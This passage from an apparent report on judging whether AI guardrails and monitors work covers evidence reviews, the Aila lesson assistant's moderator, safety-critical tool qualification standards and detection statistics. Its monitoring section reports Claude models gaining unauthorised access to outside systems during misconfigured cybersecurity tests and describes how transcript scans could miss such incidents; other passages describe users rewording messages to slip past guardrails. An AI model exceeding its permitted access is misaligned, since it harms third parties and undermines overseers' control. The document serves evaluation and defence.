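The American framework counted toward the 38% because it mentions AI Fairness 360, which includes an algorithm based on research that adopted the 80% threshold. An agency could follow the framework without running that algorithm. One of the Singaporean documents warns that SHAP and LIME may introduce bias. So the 38% is a reasonable measure of how widely official guidance repeats questionable methods, but it isn't a failure rate.

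Kaye and Dixon also warn that poor tools can create a "false sense of confidence". This is plausible, especially when a tool reduces a complicated system to one score. But counting the methods in a document doesn't show how confident its readers became or what they did as a result.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a larger review, collected from 257 research papers 791 measures of whether AI systems respect ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. About 57% of the measures assessed the model, 43% assessed its output, and some assessed both. Only 25% assessed how people interact with the output. Many did not measure harm where people experience it, and gave no guidance on what result should make a team change its system.

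The shop could have this problem with any score. If its assistant answers 92% of English questions correctly and 84% of Polish ones, the engineers can't tell from those scores whether Polish customers lose money. They would need to know which answers are wrong, because a wrong refund deadline can cost a customer the price of a kettle, while a wrong opening time is only a nuisance. They would also need to know whether customers act on the wrong answers, and how large a difference would justify delaying the release.

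### Safeguards for AI-written code

The evidence is somewhat better for safeguards in "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and let a model write it, often without reading the code line by line. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and industry sources published up to September 2026. Excluding background sources, they counted 272 instances of a source discussing a safeguard. The source only recommended the safeguard in 149 instances (55%), described it in use in 85 (31%) and evaluated it in 38 (14%).

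| Safeguard | Evaluations | Beneficial | Mixed | Limited or failed | No separate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks and tests | 22 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Human review | 15 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Running code in an isolated environment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

Human review looks better than automated checks. Eight of the nine evaluations of human review that state a result found a clear benefit, compared with seven of 18 for automated checks. But several of these benefits come from tests of a whole tool in which the safeguard was only one part, so something else may have caused them. Thirty of the 38 evaluations appeared outside peer-reviewed publications, many of them in reports on a particular tool or system, and people who build a tool have a reason to publish its successes.

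The four failures are more informative because they show how a safeguard can mislead a team. In one, a code analyser missed a flaw. In another, relying on a single scanner gave a misleading picture of the software's security. In a third, model-written tests made repairs worse. In the fourth, software passed all its functional tests but still had security holes. If the shop's coding assistant writes both a guardrail and its tests, the tests may pass because they miss the same problems as the guardrail.

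Siddeeq and colleagues found no evaluations of two other safeguards: recording where code came from and telling people when to avoid vibe coding. Both may still be good ideas. Some safeguards are easier to test than others, so the ones that have been evaluated aren't necessarily better.

### A lesson assistant in use

Oak National Academy, a public body in England, has published an unusually detailed account of checking guardrails after launch. Its assistant, Aila, has helped teachers plan lessons for pupils aged 5 to 16 since September 2024. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes four protections: instructions to the model about suitable content, a filter for malicious requests, a separate AI moderator that checks each section of a lesson, and the teacher, who reviews everything before pupils see it.

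Before launch, the team compared the moderator's judgements with those of the experts who had written Oak's existing lessons, and tried to make the assistant misbehave. After launch, it could also examine 45,000 lessons that users had created. Technical and subject experts reviewed lessons that the moderator had judged safe, sensitive or toxic. They found cases that the earlier tests had not prepared them for, including lessons about outdoor skills, particular special educational needs and events more recent than the model's training data.

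The moderator often gave a different verdict when it was re-run on finished lessons than it had given live. For example, given only the title of a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction", the live moderator might classify it as toxic and end the session. Given the whole lesson, which might be a religious studies class for 15- and 16-year-olds about the ethics of such weapons, it might only advise the teacher to handle the topic with care. The team then repeated its tests with lessons divided into sections, as they would be in use. The shop should also test its guardrail on partial conversations, because a guardrail that looks accurate on complete transcripts may have to decide after one ambiguous message.

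The example also shows how blocking can prevent a team from collecting evidence. Once the moderator ends a session at the title, nobody can learn what the rest of the lesson would have contained, so a team that looks only at the lessons its guardrail let through won't find the good ones it prevented.

Clark and colleagues report no detection or false-positive rates, and they didn't compare pupils' experiences with and without the guardrails. Their checks helped them find faults in the guardrails, but don't show how much harm the guardrails prevented or whether the teachers would have caught the same content themselves.

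### Monitoring at an AI company

AI companies also monitor their own models, on a far larger scale than the shop could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

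Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and the company found a fourth incident among them in August 2026, seven months after it happened. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

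The first stage flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, close to the 2.1% of messages that the shop's guardrail flags. But only about one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts led to a severe incident, assuming each incident corresponds to a single transcript. Most of the flags weren't mistakes, since a web address can correctly indicate internet access even when there was no break-in. Reading all the flagged transcripts at 30 seconds each would take one person about 40 years of full-time work.

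The conclusion that there were no other severe incidents therefore depends heavily on the second stage. Finding all four known incidents is a good sign, but a reviewer that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The known incidents may also have been easier to find because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The scan took place after the models had entered the systems, so it could not have prevented the original harm, though it could help prevent a repeat.

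An outside review suggests more caution about what companies publish on their monitoring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. All three work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers both monitoring that examines transcripts afterwards and controls that block actions as they happen.

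The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

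If the model's limited abilities explain most of the safety record, that record is weak evidence of how well the same monitoring would work with a more capable model. The shop's guardrail could look good for a similar reason. If the assistant has no access to customers' addresses, it won't disclose any, however poor the guardrail is. The record might be excellent for a year, then worsen once an engineer connects the assistant to the customer database.

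Anthropic provided much more non-public information for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (November 2026), which concerned the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can assess risk better when they see the original records, but even a well-supported finding of low risk doesn't show how much a particular tool contributed to safety.

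### Designs that could show cause

To learn how much harm a guardrail prevents, the shop has to estimate what would have happened without it. Several designs can help.

In silent running, or shadow mode, the guardrail blocks nothing, so engineers can see how the assistant answered each message that the guardrail would have stopped. If the guardrail flags 950 harmful messages and the assistant refused 800 of them, blocking would have prevented at most 150 bad replies. Harmful messages that the guardrail missed are much harder to find, because only about one in 19,600 unflagged messages is harmful. Silent running also can't show how people would react to blocks. Attackers might reword their messages, and employees might become less careful because they think the guardrail will catch everything.

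A randomised trial can capture those reactions. The shop would randomly choose which customers' messages go through the guardrail, then compare the harm in the two groups. It should assign customers rather than single messages, because otherwise someone whose first message is blocked could send a second one that doesn't go through the guardrail. The employees who judge the replies shouldn't know which group a customer is in.

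The rarer the harm, the larger such a trial must be. Suppose the assistant gives 200 rude replies per million messages and the guardrail only halves that number, because some people reword blocked messages until one gets through. The shop would need about 235,000 messages in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly two weeks of traffic for both groups combined. Disclosures of addresses, which the shop fears most, are much rarer, at five per million. To detect a fall from 5 to 2.5, the shop would need about 9.4 million messages in each group, or 19 months of traffic. Both trials would need to be larger in practice, because one persistent attacker can cause several bad replies.

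In a staged roll-out, everyone gets the guardrail, but at different times. Suppose half of the customers get it in March and the rest in April. Between February and March, bad replies fall from 100 to 60 in the first group and from 100 to 80 in the second, which doesn't have the guardrail yet. The first group would probably have had 20 fewer bad replies anyway, perhaps because the model had improved, so the guardrail prevented an estimated 20 more. Comparing only the first group's results before and after would put the effect at 40. The estimate of 20 assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more believable if the shop chooses the order at random.

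When nobody can control who gets a tool, researchers can compare incidents at companies with and without it. This is the weakest of the four designs. Companies with the riskiest products may be the most likely to buy guardrails, and companies that monitor more closely notice more incidents, so a useful tool can appear to cause harm. It's also easy to credit a tool that does nothing. If the shop buys a guardrail after an unusually bad month, the next month will probably be better anyway.

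Studies of whether safety tools reduce harm in use are rare, partly because they need records that most teams don't keep. Teams can easily count blocked messages, but to count harmed customers they have to find out what happened to them, which costs money and raises privacy questions. Companies that have these records may also be reluctant to publish their failures, and a vendor whose guardrail already sells well has little to gain from a trial that might show no benefit.

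The tools and the systems around them also keep changing. A hosted guardrail may get a new underlying model halfway through a 19-month trial, so the final result would describe a mixture of two products. Berman and colleagues note that teaching and medicine also face changing conditions but have developed strong traditions of evaluation. They identify more basic gaps for responsible AI toolkits, where there are no agreed measures of success and researchers have not settled what a control group should be. Many people who evaluate the tools also built them, with little time or money for either job.

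Randomised trials also raise an ethical objection because they withhold a protection from some customers. The objection is strong if the team already has good reason to think the guardrail works. The shop can then compare two guardrails, or two settings of the same one, without leaving anybody unprotected. It would learn which option is better, but not how much harm either prevents relative to no guardrail.

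### The cost of waiting

A team that waits for a trial may allow harm that a cheap tool would have prevented. Oak launched Aila without proof that its guardrails reduced harm, and deliberately made the moderator oversensitive because some pupils are only five. Clark and colleagues accepted that some teachers would see unnecessary warnings or lose a harmless lesson for the sake of safety. They plan to reduce the false positives as they learn more.

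The shop can make a similar judgement with rough numbers. If the assistant discloses five addresses a month, and the guardrail is equally likely to halve that number or do nothing, the guardrail would prevent 1.25 disclosures a month on average. The shop could therefore expect about 24 additional disclosures if it waited 19 months for somebody else's trial.

But the guardrail also wrongly blocks 19,980 messages a month. If each of those costs the shop $1 in staff time and lost sales, preventing a disclosure costs about $16,000. The shop might reasonably decide that this is too much. If a flag only made the customer log in again before continuing, at a cost of five cents, the figure would fall to about $800. The milder the response to a flag, the less evidence a team needs before it switches a guardrail on. (A second login would only help against outsiders, since a person with a valid account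 could simply log in and carry on.)

Acting early also has dangers. Kaye told VentureBeat that government agencies feel pressure to do something about AI, but that the worst outcome would be to write flawed methods into policy. A company can make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it names a guardrail in its contracts and trains its staff to use it, and then can't change course when a later test shows no benefit. But Berman and colleagues acknowledge that focusing too narrowly on evaluation can suppress new tools before anyone can improve them.

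The argument for acting on weak evidence applies to adding a guardrail. It applies much less to ending the work of the two employees who read conversations, because they are the people most likely to notice if the guardrail isn't working.

The shop can also collect better evidence while it rolls out the guardrail. If its engineers need two months to switch it on for everyone, they can choose at random which customers get it first, with almost no extra work. They would have to record bad replies to customers with and without it from the start, because they can't reconstruct the comparison once everyone has the guardrail.

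## How do other fields decide to trust a tool?

Before carmakers rely on a compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions for a chip), they work out what could happen if it made a mistake and how likely somebody would be to notice, and then decide how much proof they need. They don't run randomised trials to find out whether the compiler prevents accidents. This is tool qualification, a formal process for showing that people can trust a tool for a stated use in safety-critical engineering. The online shop doesn't have to follow such a process, but it also wants to rely on a tool whose errors may go unnoticed.

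### Cars

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that engineers first rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. A broken rear light might rate an A, and an airbag that goes off by itself might rate a D.

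The engineers then assess each tool they use to build the software:

1. They decide whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the car's software or hide one that is already there. If it couldn't, the tool impact is TI1. If it could, or if they can't tell, it is TI2.
2. They judge how likely they are to prevent or catch such an error elsewhere in their work. High confidence is TD1, medium confidence is TD2 and anything less is TD3.
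3. They combine the two ratings into a tool confidence level. A TI1 tool always gets TCL1. A TI2 tool gets TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, matching its TD number.
4. A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. Engineers have to qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool, according to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*.

The name "confidence level" is confusing, because a higher number means that the tool needs more proof.

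The standard offers four ways to qualify a tool. Engineers can show that it has worked well in earlier use, evaluate how its maker developed it, test it against its requirements, or choose a tool whose maker followed a safety standard. Siemens notes that how suitable each method is depends on the ASIL. For a TCL3 tool, the standard favours earlier use and a review of the maker's process at ASIL A and B. At C and D, where an error could kill somebody, it favours testing or development to a safety standard.

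The confidence level depends on how a tool is used, so a team can lower it without changing the tool. In *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of a compiler used in testing. If the compiler introduces an error into the product's code, the tests will probably reveal it, because engineers compare the product's outputs with the expected values. If it introduces an error into the test program instead, the test may pass when it should fail, so the team needs another check, such as repeating the tests with a different compiler.

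The researchers applied this analysis to a real set of 37 tools for car software, with 136 distinct uses. At first, 11 of the tools needed qualification. After the team added checks, many as simple as having somebody read a log file, only one did. The analysis took about two days per tool on average. The researchers found that it saved money, but most of them worked for Validas, which makes software for this kind of analysis, so they had an interest in that result. Still, the example shows how a team can make a tool acceptable by adding checks to the work around it.

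The shop can do the same. If the database released an address only to a customer logged in to the account, a stranger's request that got past the guardrail would do much less damage, and the shop would need less proof of the guardrail's detection rate. The shop would need more proof if it ended the two employees' daily reading, because missed requests would then do more damage.

### Aircraft and industrial machinery

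Aviation has a separate document for tools, DO-330, which engineers use alongside DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. They rate the software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. As Rapita Systems explains, a tool needs qualification when a team uses it to meet one of the standard's objectives without verifying its output. The required level runs from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

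| What the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Fail to detect an error, when the team has cut other checks because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Fail to detect an error, with the other checks still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle row applies when, for example, aircraft engineers skip another check because a scanner found no flaws. They then need stronger proof that the scanner works. For level A and B software, the decision to skip the check is enough on its own to move the scanner from TQL-5 to TQL-4.

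AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document* describes DO-330 as independent of any one industry. Other fields can adopt it if they define their own criteria for choosing a qualification level.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools into three classes. *IEC 61508 – Why Tool Qualification* (EL-Sayed, 2024) gives examples. A text editor is T1 because its output can't end up in the running software. A program that analyses code for mistakes is T2 because it can miss a fault but can't create one. A compiler is T3 because it can create a fault. By the same logic, garak would be T2, and a coding assistant that writes the shop's guardrail would be T3.

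EL-Sayed, who works for the testing company UL Solutions, criticises the current edition because it doesn't adjust the requirements for T2 and T3 tools to the danger involved. The draft third edition does. It grades the confidence a tool needs from 1 to 4, and the table shows the minimum for some cases:

| Safety impact (4 is highest) | Can miss a fault; errors visible in its output | Can miss a fault; no check | Can insert a fault; errors visible in its output | Can insert a fault; no check |
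|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | None | 1 |
| 2 | None | 1 | None | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

These figures come from EL-Sayed's 2024 slides, and the final ones may differ. Voting on the new edition closed on November 13, 2026, according to IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The details differ, but engineers in all three fields require more proof before trusting a tool when the consequences of an undetected error are worse. A popularity count or a readiness level doesn't change with those consequences, so neither can be used to decide how much proof is enough.

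### When past use counts

Accepting a tool because it has worked before may sound like trusting a download count, but engineers attach strict conditions to it. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, derive them from a mathematical model of how software fails. The software contains a few hidden errors, and unpredictable inputs set them off now and then. If the errors are rare, independent of one another and equally likely to appear this month and next, past use can give a valid estimate of the failure rate. This leads to four conditions:

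- The version is the same. If the maker fixes a bug, the result usually counts as a different product.
- The conditions of use are similar and typical.
- Somebody has recorded how much use the product has had, including when it was switched off.
- Users can observe every failure, and somebody records it.

The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987, shows why the conditions matter. Using rough assumptions, Schäbe and Braband estimate that hospitals had given about 50,000 treatments without an accident before the first incident. Even if each treatment counts as an hour of use, that is only a sixth of the 300,000 failure-free hours that IEC 61508 requires for its lowest safety level.

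One of the machine's software faults appeared only when an operator entered an unusual series of keystrokes within eight seconds. The fault had been there from the start, but operators needed practice before they could type fast enough to trigger it. The shop's guardrail can similarly begin to fail as people learn what to type to get past it.

In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket failed because of software reused from its predecessor, Ariane 4. The engineers had reduced their testing because the software had a good record. But Ariane 5 flew a different path with greater horizontal acceleration, which produced a number the software couldn't convert, and the main and backup computers both crashed. Even if the software worked on all 116 Ariane 4 missions, including those after the accident, those missions couldn't have tested it on numbers that only Ariane 5 could produce.

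A guardrail's advertised user numbers usually fail most of these conditions, since they leave out the version, the kind of traffic and the misses.

### The rule of three

When a team does have a suitable record, it can calculate what the absence of failures shows. Suppose a guardrail misses each harmful message with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it misses none of *n* messages is

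(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5% and take natural logarithms of both sides:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the shop's guardrail catches all of 1,000 harmful messages, its miss rate is probably no higher than 0.3%. (For 300 trials the bound is 1%. The 1.3% quoted earlier for a test with 300 harmless items comes from a two-sided interval, which is wider.)

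The 300,000 hours in the Therac-25 example come from the same calculation, with hours in place of messages. To support a claim of at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, a product must run for three times that long without one. EL-Sayed applies the rule to a target of one failure per million hours, which requires three million hours without a failure, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence.

The rule assumes that somebody would notice every failure. Suppose the shop notices only one miss in ten, for example because the other nine victims never complain. The probability that a harmful message leads to a noticed miss is then *p*/10, so a month without noticed misses shows only that *p*/10 is below about 3/*n*. The bound on *p* itself becomes 30/*n*. After 1,000 harmful messages and no noticed misses, the shop could conclude the following:

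| Share of misses the shop notices | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| All | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | No useful bound |

The shop's candidate misses 10% of harmful messages. If the shop noticed one in every thousand of these misses, it would notice none in about nine months out of ten. The shop would also need to know what fraction of misses it notices, which it could estimate by having people read a random sample of messages.

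In 1993 the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this kind of reasoning to argue that testing can't establish extremely high reliability. Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate that, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying nonstop. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if an assessor knows only that a system has run for some time without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing.

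The shop's needs are more modest. It would need three million messages without a disclosure to show that its assistant discloses fewer than one address per million messages. That takes three months if the shop notices every disclosure and 30 months if it notices one in ten. Better monitoring would therefore give the shop this evidence sooner.

### Medical tools

Most of the rules above concern whether a tool works as specified and how its maker built it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges something closer to efficacy when it qualifies medical device development tools. These tools, such as questionnaires about the severity of a patient's symptoms, are used to measure how safe or effective a medical device is.

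The FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* explains that the agency examines whether a tool produces scientifically plausible measurements within a specified "context of use". If it does, any company can use the tool in that context, and the FDA will accept it without new proof that it is suitable. The FDA also publishes a summary of the evidence for each qualified tool, including its advantages and limitations.

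The FDA's programme for qualifying medical device development tools is voluntary and free, but small. *FDA Medical Device Development Tools MDDT Program Guide* (Chen, 2026) lists 21 qualified tools as of July. Few makers may want to do the work of qualifying a tool, since their competitors benefit too.

The closest equivalent for AI safety would be a qualified benchmark or test tool. An agency might accept a set of test messages for judging guardrails on English retail chats, and publish a warning that the set doesn't cover Polish. The shop could then compare guardrails without first investigating the test. Qualifying the test set wouldn't mean approving any of the guardrails, just as qualifying a questionnaire doesn't mean approving a heart implant.

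### Antivirus software

Antivirus products are the established tools most like guardrails. They try to catch harmful items among many harmless ones, and criminals keep changing the harmful ones to avoid detection. Independent laboratories such as AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria have tested these products for many years.

The laboratories test on recent malware, because a product can easily recognise a file that its makers have already studied. In one kind of test, AV-Comparatives sends computers to web addresses that are actively spreading malware. The products run in parallel, with their usual updates, and the testers record whether each computer becomes infected. They also try harmless files and websites, so a product that blocks everything does badly. AV-TEST repeats its tests through the year and scores protection, speed and usability, which includes false alarms.

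AV-Comparatives has also stopped updating products on a set date and tested them on malware that appeared later. This measures how well the products recognise threats their makers hadn't seen. Young's comparison of guardrails on public and new prompts had a similar purpose, but it was a single study with 145 new prompts.

Antivirus makers often pay to take part in these tests, and the tests use malware in circulation, which may not resemble an attack aimed at one company. Small differences between the leading products mean little, because a product that stops all of 400 samples could still miss up to 0.75% of such threats, by the rule of three. Antivirus testers do have a big advantage over people who test guardrails, because they can check whether malware has infected a computer, while the right label for a message can be a matter of opinion.

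### What carries over to AI safety tools

The car industry's rules for tools cover software that engineers use to build a car, not the software that runs in it. Test tools such as garak fit those rules fairly well. A guardrail runs in the finished product, so it is more like the airbag controller than the compiler, and a carmaker would apply the stricter rules for the car's own software. So the shop should, if anything, want more proof for its guardrail than for its scanner.

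The habit of looking for checks elsewhere applies to both, as does Slotosch and colleagues' warning that backup tools may fail together if they share a component. Two guardrails with different names may be versions of the same model and miss the same messages, in which case buying the second adds little.

A model's randomness is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Schäbe and Braband's method depends on errors appearing at random, and they can treat randomness inside the software the same way as randomness in its inputs. Making a guardrail give the same answer every time does not help much, because it could miss the same threat every time. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that repeatable output is not validation, and that validation evidence alone is not formal qualification.

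Attackers are a much bigger problem, because they look for errors deliberately. IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious action when they identify hazards, but otherwise leaves it to other standards. Suppose the shop checks every message for a year and finds that its guardrail caught all 12,000 harmful ones. The rule of three gives a miss rate of at most 0.025%, but only for messages like that year's. Then somebody posts a wording online that always gets through, and 500 people try it the next day. The shop normally gets about 33 harmful messages a day, so the guardrail would miss more than 90% of the harmful messages that day.

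EL-Sayed notes that IEC 61508 requires each new version of a support tool to be qualified. If a hosted guardrail changes every month and the shop restarts its count of harmful messages each time, the count never gets beyond about 1,000, so the shop's bound would never fall below 0.3%, even with perfect monitoring. Littlewood, Strigini and Kizito Salako have studied how far an old version's record can support trust in a replacement that engineers believe is better. Their work gives a team some credit for past experience, but the team still needs grounds for believing the new version is better.

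The shop could avoid the problem by downloading a guardrail and never updating it. Its record would then refer to a single version, but attackers would have longer to find that version's weaknesses. Antivirus testing handles this conflict better than tool qualification does. Because the laboratories let products update and test them repeatedly, the results show how well each maker keeps up with new threats. A guardrail that has done well in six such tests, each with new messages, would have better evidence behind it than one with a certificate for a version that its maker has since replaced.

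Even a long run of good test results applies only to the people and messages tested. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), which cites much of the research on testing without failures, argues that an LLM's reliability depends on who is using it. If so, the shop would need separate records of test results for its English and Polish customers.

### Qualifying tools that use AI

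Engineers have begun to apply tool qualification to AI, mostly to models that help them write and check software, but the rules are still incomplete. ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800, its guidance on AI in road vehicles, provides no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. A draft of another standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

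*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) applies the ISO 26262 approach to a set of AI tools that would design, write, test and review car software. Conventional tools would check the results, for example by analysing the code and measuring how much of it the tests run, and few steps would still need a person. Slotosch describes the idea as mainly theoretical and not yet tried in practice, so nobody yet knows whether the conventional checks would catch enough of the AI tools' mistakes.

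In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of LLMs in safety engineering by how independently the model acts, how much its output affects the product and how easily people can observe that output. The last two correspond roughly to tool impact and error detection in ISO 26262. Autonomy is the new element. It matters because a person who approves each step can stop an error that an agent working alone would build on. Thomas and Wagner also warn against both over-reliance and rejecting useful tools without good reason.

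*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a method in which an engineer writes the specification, an LLM writes code in a restricted form of Java, and conventional tools translate the code into a mathematical model and check it against the specification. The LLM doesn't produce the proof, so it can make mistakes as long as the tools catch them. Certification would still require qualified tools, evidence about the development process and a check that the specification is right.

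None of these proposals was designed for a chatbot's guardrail. The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 series comes closer in that its scope, as described by BSI, the British standards body, includes using conventional technology to keep an AI system safe. The shop's login rule for addresses would be a simple example. Engineers can specify the rule exactly and test it thoroughly, and a new wording that fools the assistant won't make the database release an address to a stranger.

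## How can a team test whether a tool is good enough for its own use?

Carmakers decide what a tool is for, and how much harm its mistakes could do, before they ask for proof. The online shop can start its own test the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under which assumptions.
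2. List the safeguards, including any that keep attackers out altogether and any that keep the others working.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are good enough, and have outsiders collect or check some of it.
4. Plan when to test again.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The institute wrote these steps for companies that build the most advanced models, but a shop can follow them too. The shop should set its standard before it tests the tool, because a team that has already seen a score of 95% will be tempted to decide that 95% is enough. It probably can't borrow a standard. Even for advanced models' safeguards against biological misuse, there is no agreed way to judge whether they work, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*.

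### Stating the requirement

The shop's engineers write down two limits. They can tolerate missing 100 of the 1,000 harmful messages a month, or 10%, because staff can handle that many complaints. They will accept only one disclosure of a customer's address a year. If strangers make 20 attempts a month to get an address, and nothing else would stop them, the guardrail can miss only one attempt in 240, or about 0.4%.

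A team that can't agree on a limit can compare the new system with whatever it replaces. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach. If the shop's telephone staff gave out two addresses last year, a new system that gives out one a year would be an improvement.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens after a flag. Blocking a customer might cost the shop $1, while asking the customer to rephrase might cost five cents. The engineers choose to ask for a rephrase, and they guess that an average miss costs $20. These figures are rough, but colleagues can challenge them once they are written down.

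### Collecting messages

Harmful messages are so rare that staff would have to read about 300,000 messages at random to find 300, which would take more than 800 hours at ten seconds each. The engineers instead search complaints, requests the assistant refused, and messages that any of several filters gave even a low score. They can't rely on the candidate guardrail's own flags, because it would catch every harmful message in a test made up of messages it had already flagged.

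Two employees then label each message without seeing the guardrail's verdict. If they often disagree, the shop's policy is too vague and needs more examples.

This search can't find harmful messages that all the sources miss, so the measured detection rate is probably too high. Reading a sample of the remaining traffic hardly helps. If staff read 3,000 of those messages and found nothing harmful, the harmful share could still be as high as one in a thousand by the rule of three, which is the shop's estimate for all its traffic.

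Over two months the engineers collect 600 harmful messages. They use 300 to choose a threshold and save the other 300 for the test, because a threshold usually performs better on the messages used to choose it than on new ones.

### Running silently and setting the threshold

Some products can check messages without acting on them. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that evaluates messages without blocking any. Another AWS service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and lets the customer decide how to respond, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. Engineers who save these scores can test any threshold on them later.

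False positives take much less work to measure than misses, because staff only have to read the flagged messages. At a false-positive rate of 2%, a day's 33,000 or so messages produce about 700 flags. Judging a flag takes longer than skimming a message, but one person spending 30 seconds on each flag can check them all in about six hours.

Suppose the guardrail has the detection and false-positive rates given earlier for thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and at 0.4 it catches 95% of harmful messages and flags 2% of harmless ones. The table shows what the shop gains and loses each month by lowering the threshold:

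| Change | Extra harmful messages caught | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail to 0.8 | 750 | 1,998 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 to 0.5 | 150 | 7,992 | 53 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 50 | 9,990 | 200 |
| 0.4 to 0.3 | 10 | 19,980 | 1,998 |

A miss costs the shop $20 and a false alarm five cents, so catching one more harmful message is worth up to 400 false alarms. The shop should lower the threshold to 0.4 but no further. If each false alarm cost $1, a catch would be worth only 20 false alarms, and the best threshold would be 0.8.

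*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two other rules. One picks the threshold with the highest sum of the detection rate and the share of harmless messages let through. This rule would also choose 0.4 for the shop, but it ignores how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the guardrail misses none of them. One oddly worded insult that scored 0.05 could then make the guardrail flag a large share of the shop's customers.

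### What 285 out of 300 shows

At a threshold of 0.4, the guardrail catches 285 of the 300 harmful messages in the test, or 95%. A different 300 messages would have given a slightly different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of detection rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a measured rate *p* and *n* messages, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

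where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 300, this becomes

(0.9564 ± 0.0255) ÷ 1.0128,

or about 92% to 97%. The shop should therefore expect the guardrail to miss between about 30 and 80 harmful messages a month. Even the worse figure is within its limit of 100.

Suppose 30 of the 300 messages are in Polish and the guardrail catches 27 of them, or 90%. The same formula gives

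(0.9640 ± 0.1250) ÷ 1.1281,

or about 74% to 97%. The guardrail may work as well in Polish as in English, or it may miss a quarter of harmful Polish messages. The engineers can't tell which without more Polish messages, and the good overall result doesn't help them.

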